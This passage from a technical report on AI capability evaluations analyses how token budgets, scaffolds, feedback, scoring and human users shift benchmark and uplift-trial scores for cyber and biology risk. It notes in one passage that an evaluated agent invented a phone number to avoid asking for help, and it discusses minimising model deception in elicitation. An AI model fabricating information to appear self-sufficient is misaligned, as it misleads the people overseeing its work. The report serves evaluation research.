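| Attempts | 25, averaged | One, after two dry runs | Hundreds |
| Help during the run | None | Five interventions | As little as possible |
| Preparation | ? | Eight person-hours and $50 | Similar, spread over many apps |
| Result | 80.8% | App published | Share of apps approved |

The model's name matches, but the two descriptions of its reasoning setting don't establish that it reasoned equally hard in both tests. The results also measure different things, since one is an average and the other is a single success. The spammer would want to know the approval rate over hundreds of submissions, which this anchor result could not supply even if the analyst resolved every question mark.

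The interventions are easier to judge because Kapoor and colleagues gave a reason for each. Four were needed because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth came after the agent lost track of its login details. A spammer would also face Apple's rules, so most of that help belongs in the target column as well. The researchers had also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. When a form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking, and the researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged this. If the record omitted the wording of the prompt, a reader might treat the invented number as ordinary behaviour.

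### What the norms ask for

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an early set of elicitation guidelines in 2024. METR advises evaluators to give the model the best scaffold and tools available, improve its performance on a set of practice tasks, and then run the real test. Evaluators should also sort failures by cause. Spurious failures, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have little to do with capability and are easy to fix, so evaluators should fix them even during the final test. Real failures, such as bad reasoning about a technical concept, count against the model if an honest effort on the practice tasks did not fix them. Evaluators may treat a failure as either spurious or real if fixing it would help on some tasks and hurt on others.

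Evaluators then explain why each imperfect run fell short and state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking that statement later by asking another team to try to improve the score. It called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Following this advice in only one of the two tests creates a mismatch. A team can read ten transcripts of a simulated attack and repair every spurious failure, but few teams will read thousands of benchmark transcripts. The anchor results would then rise relative to the proxy scores, especially for the models with the most spurious failures. The analyst can see this mismatch in the row for failed runs.

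Guidance in Europe has more legal weight. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3.2 of the Code, as summarised in the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the company expects people to use the model.

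Those requirements can conflict when the claim is about amateurs, who could not match experts' state-of-the-art elicitation. Expert elicitation is a cautious choice for a single test, but if only the proxy gets it, the calibration has the same fault as in the tuned-scaffold example. As summarised, the appendix sets a standard for each evaluation but does not require two evaluations of a model to use the same conditions.

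The Future of Life Institute also compared this standard with what eight developers disclosed about their 2025 models. It found relevant information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Even the fuller disclosures leave gaps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model, mentions scaffolding, prompting and custom training "where relevant" but does not specify which evaluations used which, so an analyst can't tell whether the hacking exercises and the simulated networks tested the same variant of GPT-5.

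The record lists the number of attempts separately from the time allowed for each, because the same total time can be divided in different ways. For machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both total about 32 hours, but the shorter runs give the model more fresh starts, while the longer runs give it more time to recover from a mistake.

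Companies sometimes withhold details that could help an attacker. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to the reporting standard STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) as a way to describe methods more fully without publishing dangerous information. Most of the record above should be safe to publish in any case, because a token count or a number of attempts would not help anyone make a virus.

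### What outside evaluators can do

Companies often run the benchmarks themselves and leave an anchor study to an outside institute, which can use only the access the company gives it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes from a version without refusal training. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each token. White-box access also includes the model's internal workings.

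Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the EU Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), but note that the Code is open to interpretation. They consider the middle level (AL2) clearly achievable for companies.

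Time is often the tightest limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests in so little time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists other resources that companies should provide under the Code, including computing budgets and engineering support.

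If a company has spent weeks tuning its benchmark runs, an institute's short access to the model is enough to create an elicitation mismatch. Longer access has a drawback too, because the company may keep changing the model during the 20 days of access, so the version the institute tests can differ from the released one. The record should therefore include the date of access as well as the model's name.

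### What published papers leave out

Many of these entries are missing from the academic literature. For the *Frontier Lag* audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of research papers and used a language model to identify 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks. Medicine was the largest field, so the audit is better evidence about academic testing in general than about studies of dangerous capability.

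The audit's main measure is the gap between the strongest model in each paper and the strongest one publicly available when the researchers ran their test. Gringras and Salahshoor express this gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They could calculate it for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

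The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave the date of the evaluation, and for the others the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay between evaluation and publication raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median was 3.52.

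Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem a "publication elicitation gap", but the 10.45 points measure only the choice of model, because the index gives each model one score regardless of the tools a paper used with it. An old model still provides a valid calibration point if its two tests used comparable conditions, though the analyst then has to extrapolate further to reach new models. Unknown conditions are worse, because the point may be off by a logit with no sign of the error.

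The audit measures whether papers disclose their elicitation settings. Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools disclosed tool use, and 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The share of papers disclosing complete settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor settings might add up, with nine successive downgrades that lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This can't serve as an estimate of the effect of elicitation, because the three steps based on direct measurements also switch to older models, and the other six are interpolated from the nearest public comparisons. To fill in a setting missing from the record, an analyst has to ask the researchers for their logs or test the model again. If neither is possible,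 the calibration needs a margin of error based on how much that setting usually changes a score.

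## How much budgets, attempts and scaffolds change a score

If the record lacks a setting, the analyst needs to know how much that setting usually changes a score. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary the conditions while keeping the model and tasks the same. The measured effects range from almost zero to more than a logit. None of the experiments varied the skill of a human user, so their results apply to models working alone.

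### One scaffold for six models

For their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six worked in the same scaffold, a simple loop called ReAct in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats.

The experiment covered five benchmarks. The models had tools for TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering problems) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics). They had no tools for HealthBench (answers in medical conversations) or Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields).

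Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned. An attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens, or when another language model judged that its last three submissions gave the same answer. Attempts with feedback also ended at the first correct answer.

McFadyen and colleagues present the results as cumulative success curves. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that attempt i had used when it first reached its best score, sᵢ. The attempt counts as zero before that point and as sᵢ from then on:

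Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < κᵢ, and sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ(t)

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, S(t) is the share of the N attempts that produced a correct answer within t tokens. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided a smaller budget would not have changed how the models used their tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual published budget with the score at the study's cap. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column divides the gain by log₁₀(cap / usual budget) to put the benchmarks on a common scale.

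| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

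The two large gains were on FrontierMath, where the average score rose from roughly 51% to 62%, and Humanity's Last Exam, where it rose from 30% to 42%. Each gain is about half a logit. The spread between models (11.0 and 10.4 points, respectively) was nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because there were only twelve tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by 8 points, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

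The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading for a different reason. The cap was only 1.4 times the highest usual budget, so it gave the models little extra room. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An analyst who saw only the 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench would badly underestimate how far a run that stopped at 1 million tokens falls short. Readers can interpret a gain from extra tokens only if they know both of the budgets being compared.

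HealthBench is an exception, since 625 times the usual budget barely raised scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the cap. They measured the gain over the last doubling of the budget and counted a curve as rising if that gain was equivalent to at least 1 point per tenfold increase:

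[S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2 ≥ 1 point

This is a low threshold, because a curve passes it by gaining 0.3 points over the last doubling. All six models passed on TerminalBench and none did on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback, and only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 were still improving with it. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

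Analysts will often lack the starting point for such a correction. McFadyen and colleagues checked how 61 published sources had run these benchmarks and AISI's two hacking tests, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Why newer models gain more

A token cap first cuts off the successful runs that would use the most tokens. Across 78 capture-the-flag exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. The relation is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A cap therefore has little effect on the score of a weak model, which would fail the long tasks at any budget, but it removes a strong model's advantage on those tasks.

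McFadyen and colleagues tested this explanation task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Using a regression, they estimated that a task of average difficulty was more likely to be within the newest model's reach than the oldest's, by 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first two, most of the improvement came on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench.

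Greater efficiency has the opposite effect. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a typical capture-the-flag exercise within its reach, so a tight cap hurts old models more on easy tasks. On this suite, the gain in reach had the larger effect. The rise in score per tenfold increase in tokens had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date, where 1 would mean that each model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

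These differences can change how fast the field appears to progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it reaches a given success rate. AISI puts the 80% horizon of the best models on its hacking exercises at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

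A tight cap in the anchor study lowers strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, which makes the fitted line in a calibration too flat.

### Submissions, feedback and separate runs

On some benchmarks, letting a model resubmit raises its score more than giving it extra tokens. Between the first submission and the best result reached, scores rose by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10 on TerminalBench and 6 on FrontierMath. Nearly doubling the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points. Most published tests that state a rule on submissions allow only one, so an anchor study that lets the model keep trying will differ from them considerably.

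Feedback helps more on some tasks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, models started at about 24% in both conditions and reached 50% with feedback and 33% without it, a difference of 0.7 logits. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

A calibration should use the same feedback that is available in the target conditions. McFadyen and colleagues regard correctness feedback as most realistic where an external check, such as running code, can verify the answer. An attacker usually finds out at once that an exploit has failed, whereas a person following a laboratory protocol may wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

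The effects of extra tokens and extra submissions overlap, so they should not be added together. On Humanity's Last Exam, models used much of the larger token budget on many short attempts at an answer. Most of those tokens would have gone unused if the test had ended at the first submission.

An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens among separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised solve rates from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Solve rates rose by 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a short run may end before the model makes useful progress.

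Newer models gained less from separate runs on all five benchmarks. They also tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they got more answers right the first time. Limiting attempts therefore tends to lower scores more for older models, while limiting tokens tends to do so for newer ones. Each benchmark had only six models, so these trends are suggestive at best.

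### Capture-the-flag exercises and The Last Ones

The study also reuses AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests that fit well as proxy and anchor. The proxy is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. The anchor is The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a cap of 100 million. Both tests have results for five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the later version of Mythos Preview.

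The conditions match better than in most such pairs. Models ran in simple scaffolds that summarised earlier text, had five attempts at each task, and were told whether they had finished but not whether they were making progress. The visible difference is the token cap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the exercises only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. At that rate, raising the cap on the exercises to 100 million tokens might add 3 or 4 percentage points.

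Equal caps would not have removed the mismatch. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million on both tests would therefore have left the exercise results largely unchanged but reduced every completion rate on the range to zero, leaving no variation to analyze. McFadyen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring the range on the share of its 32 steps that a model completed.

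All ten models with capture-the-flag results were still improving at the 50 million cap. The proxy scores therefore understate what the models could do for an attacker with a larger budget, and the newer models' steeper curves suggest that their scores are too low by a larger amount. That would make the fitted line too steep.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't get any further into the network. The newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high average, short of full completion. If the shortfall is largest for the models in the middle, it mainly affects the height of the line. For example, if the five models were evenly spaced in capability and the middle three each lost one logit on the range, the slope would stay correct but the line would sit 0.6 logits too low.

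A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has no shortfall. A better scaffold might have got Sonnet 4.5 past the step where it stopped, and adding tokens in the old scaffold wouldn't reveal that. AISI says it can't precisely separate the effect of scaffold design on its results from the effect of the model. The anchor is also a single network, so five points on it are weak evidence of how well the exercises predict attacks on other networks.

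Cost is little reason to assume that attackers would work under a low token cap, since a small criminal group could pay for dozens of runs. An attempt at an exercise with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, and McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for a run of The Last Ones.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Scaffolds differ in too many ways to be placed on a single scale, so experiments can only compare particular ones. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a plan, acts on it, reviews the answer and can ask for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using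 tools and then carries it out.

Starace publicly registered the predictions, then ran five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) three times on each task. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. This was the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points (1.4 logits). GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart on the same tasks.

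A scaffold can change the slope of a calibration only if its effect differs between models. Starace tested for such a difference (a statistical interaction) and found strong evidence of one, with p < 0.0001 under each of three ways of handling failed runs. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier tasks, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction.

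Starace acknowledges a serious flaw in the headline gap. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor, so the comparison mixes the scaffold's structure with its tools. The clean comparison is between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. On the harder tasks, they differed by 1 point for Opus, 3.5 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku, which did far worse with the planner-executor scaffold. The gap was 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. Among the Claude models, the gap therefore shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, which is the pattern Starace rejected, though Gemini's larger gap shows that the pattern isn't universal. The Claude results also agree with the shrinking gap between Codex and a bare command line on SWE-Bench Pro.

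A software defect also makes the size of the gap uncertain. An error in fetching web pages ended 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure leaves these runs out, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The error occurred after the scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from the running text, which is more likely in long runs, so the lost runs may have been on harder tasks. For Opus in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, 180 of 258 attempts succeeded and 43 ended in this error. Without the defect, its score would be between 70% and 86%, which is 14 to 31 points above ReAct.

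Starace had also planned to run the models with their reasoning mode on, but switched it off because of the cost. A model that reasons before acting might benefit less from a scaffold that makes it plan. One independent researcher ran the study, and no one else has yet repeated it with equal tools and reasoning on.

### Evidence that scaffolds matter little

Two larger studies found small average effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, which test for social bias, untruthful answers, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent.

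A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered scores by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls and combines the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options from the parts, so the models were answering a different kind of question. An evaluator could easily mistake this fault for a change in the model's behaviour.

The averages also combine opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so using the average would give a large error for both models. It is unclear how far any of these numbers apply to dangerous capabilities, because a scaffold can do little to help with a short question about bias. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work because Opus 4.6 helped build the test software.

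The other study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), concerns capability. Across more than 25,000 runs, three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b) attempted tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown compounds. Each model used both a ReAct scaffold and one built around structured tool calls. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate sets of questions. In the abstract, the researchers attribute that 41.4% to the base model as a whole.

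The share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on how much the models differ, so a small share doesn't imply a small shift in scores. Suppose three models have capabilities of −2, 0 and 2 logits, and one scaffold is half a logit better than another for all of them. The choice of scaffold then accounts for about 2% of the variance. If the models' capabilities are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the same half logit accounts for 27%. GPT-4o is more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models in this study were far apart in capability, while both scaffolds were simple loops. The same caution applies to Gringras's finding that scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance and the choice of benchmark 15.1%.

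Ríos-García and colleagues also gave models much stronger help by starting them off with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps raised performance in machine-learning tasks with a clear procedure, but in identifying compounds, models improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This is better evidence of scaffolds' limits than the variance figure, because even a very good scaffold could not supply most of a solution that nobody has found yet.

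The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Starace's largest effect involves a change of tools, while the small effects come from comparisons of similar agent loops or from questions that need no tools. Differences between models remain in every case, and these differences bias a calibration.

### Scoring rules

Two evaluators can also get different scores from the same transcripts. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in an attempt was correct. When they rescored the no-feedback runs by counting only one submission per attempt, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't tell which answer is right would get results closer to the lower score, although a small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out a good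 answer.

Grading errors also affect scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, graded Humanity's Last Exam. A check against two stronger models, which almost always agreed with each other, found that it had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers and accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong ones. Some models in the feedback condition must therefore have been told that a correct answer was wrong, so the benefit of accurate feedback would be slightly larger than the study found.

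Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, scores rose by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 on sycophancy, but fell by 9.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free-form ones. Gringras also rescored some responses with a simple search for phrases that signal a refusal. Relying on that search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

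A scoring change can affect a calibration as much as a new scaffold would, but it is much easier to correct. If the evaluators kept the transcripts, they can rescore them all with one rule without running any model again.

### Applying these effects to other tests

An analyst who doesn't know one of the settings behind a score can use these results to judge whether the score is likely too high or too low, and sometimes roughly by how much. None of the results is precise enough to correct the score. The logit values in the table are approximate because they come from average scores.

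| Change | Effect | Can support | Can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath (McFadyen and colleagues) | 12 points, 0.5 logits | Expecting a shortfall in hard mathematics tests with small budgets | A correction for any one model, given 12 tasks and a wide spread |
| 64,000 to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam (same study) | 12 points, 0.5 logits | Tests that allow repeated submissions | Tests that end at the first answer |
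| 10 million to 50 million tokens on hacking exercises (AISI) | About 8% of tasks newly solved | Other long hacking exercises with recent models | Biology, or models from before late 2025 |
| Feedback on each answer in Humanity's Last Exam (McFadyen and colleagues) | 17 points, 0.7 logits | Targets in which an attacker can check each attempt quickly | Work with slow or unclear feedback |
| Ten short runs in place of one long run on HealthBench (same study) | 28 points, 1.3 logits | Short questions, if the user can recognise a good answer | Attacks with many dependent steps |
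| ReAct to planner-actor-rater, Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA tasks (Starace) | 14 to 31 points, 0.6 to 1.6 logits | Testing a second scaffold before trusting a score | The effect of structure alone, since the tools differed |
| Choice between two planning scaffolds with equal tools (same study) | 1 to 26 points, depending on the model | Expecting some weaker models to depend heavily on their scaffold | Models with reasoning switched on |
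| Direct question to ReAct on safety benchmarks (Gringras) | 0.8 points on average | Averages over many models on short questions | A single model, or any test of dangerous capability |
| ReAct to structured tool calls on scientific tasks (Ríos-García and colleagues) | 1.5% of explained variance | Treating two simple loops as similar when the models are far apart | A shift in logits, or a comparison of closely matched models |

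## Anchor studies in which people use the model

In a trial with people, the participants do the eliciting. Each one decides what to ask, which model to use, whether to believe the reply and when to give up, whereas in the experiments on budgets and scaffolds, engineers chose the conditions and software applied them identically to every run. The participants' skill, training and persistence are therefore test conditions, just as a token budget is.

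If a safety claim is about people who use chatbots well, but the trial recruits people who don't, whatever the participants fail to get out of the model becomes part of the anchor shortfall, s_y. This loss is hard to see in the trial result, which measures only how the model and user perform together. Researchers can measure the loss by also testing the model alone on the same tasks, but only if the tasks are done on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench.

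### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The main outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues was whether a participant completed three core laboratory tasks. Of the 77 people with model access, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the ratio of the two rates is imprecise, at 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They had planned the trial around completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

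They later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that model access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and at 21 of them more people in the model group got through. The models probably gave these users a modest benefit, though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

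All participants had taken a four-hour course on using language models, which covered prompting and made-up answers but used no examples from the study. Those with model access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Their total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Even the heaviest user used fewer tokens than AISI allows for one attempt at an easier hacking exercise, although the two counts may treat re-read text differently.

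Hong and colleagues could count image uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, because the exported Claude data did not include files. Claude produced about a quarter of the tokens, so some of the 40% counted as never uploading an image may have uploaded one to Claude.

Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier users of the model did better, as one might expect if poor elicitation held people back. They used the cell culture task, which requires keeping cells alive and growing, because the later tasks had too few successes. The odds ratio for success was 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73) for heavier use and 0.95 for image uploads. The researchers conclude that more use alone doesn't help, and that effective use may take more prompting skill than the participants had.

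That conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The interval is wide enough to include a large benefit, and participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would hide a real benefit. Token counts also measure how much people typed and read, which can be high even when their prompts are bad.

### The same kind of novice at a computer

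In a joint project of the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on biology tasks that involved no laboratory work. Ten participants from non-scientific fields answered written questions from six benchmarks, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single coding or design task under one of the two conditions.

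Model access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), equivalent to a gain of 1.4 on the logit scale.

The table shows how the novices and the models they consulted scored on the four written benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give both scores in their text.

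| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | −1.1 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | −0.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% | +1.2 |

The first two scores for models alone are probably from the best model, while the last two are averages over several models. Part of the loss in the first two rows may therefore come from novices using a weaker model, which is also a failure of elicitation.

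This comparison isolates the effect of the user much better than the laboratory trial does, because the questions are the same with and without a user and involve no manual work. The remaining differences in conditions mostly favoured the novices. The models alone received each written question with no worked examples, whereas a novice could spend at least 90 minutes on it, search the web and compare several models. A skilled user with the same resources should do at least as well as a model answering alone, so the one-logit loss on molecular biology probably understates what better users could have gained.

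The last row is less trustworthy. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. They attribute the novices' advantage there to back-and-forth work with the models, but web access could also explain it. The 13-hour virology task is also a poor comparison, because only the participants received the key research paper, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the instructions to participants left out a section that counted towards the models' grades.

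Assisted novices also beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which on most of these tests was a third or less of the time novices had. Summarizing this result as "novices with AI outperform experts" is incomplete without mentioning the difference in time.

Most novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, so blind trust doesn't explain their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This makes sense if novices can't tell good answers from bad ones, because overruling the model would then do more harm than good. But deferring would lower scores on tasks where the models are usually wrong.

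All of the results on written questions come from ten people, so the size of the loss could be quite different in another group.

### Medical advice for the public

A much larger trial made the same comparison outside biology. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

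The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a drop of about 3.5 logits. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

In the transcripts, models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so about 2 of the 3.5 logits were lost before the model made a correct suggestion. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The rest of the loss came after the model's reply. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct, so users were hardly better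 at picking the right suggestion than if they had picked at random.

Scoring may account for some of the 3.5 logits. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists five possibilities has more chances to match. The choice of care level avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one option. On that task, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and users working with them less than 44.2%, a loss of about half a logit.

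The results for care level also show that users can flatten the slope of a calibration. Alone, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Users of each model did about as well as the control group. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore fell the most, and a line fitted to these three points would be nearly flat. It would wrongly suggest that better models don't lead to better decisions, when the limit may have been the conversation between user and model. Three models are very few, but this pattern would lead a calibration to underestimate the next model.

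Bean and colleagues also tested the models on an ordinary benchmark of 236 questions, selected from medical licensing exams to cover the same conditions as their scenarios. Model scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, the benchmark score was above 80% while the human score was below 20%.

They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. The two groups found different scenarios hard, and their scores for naming conditions showed no relation. Evaluators can't yet replace novices with simulations like this one.

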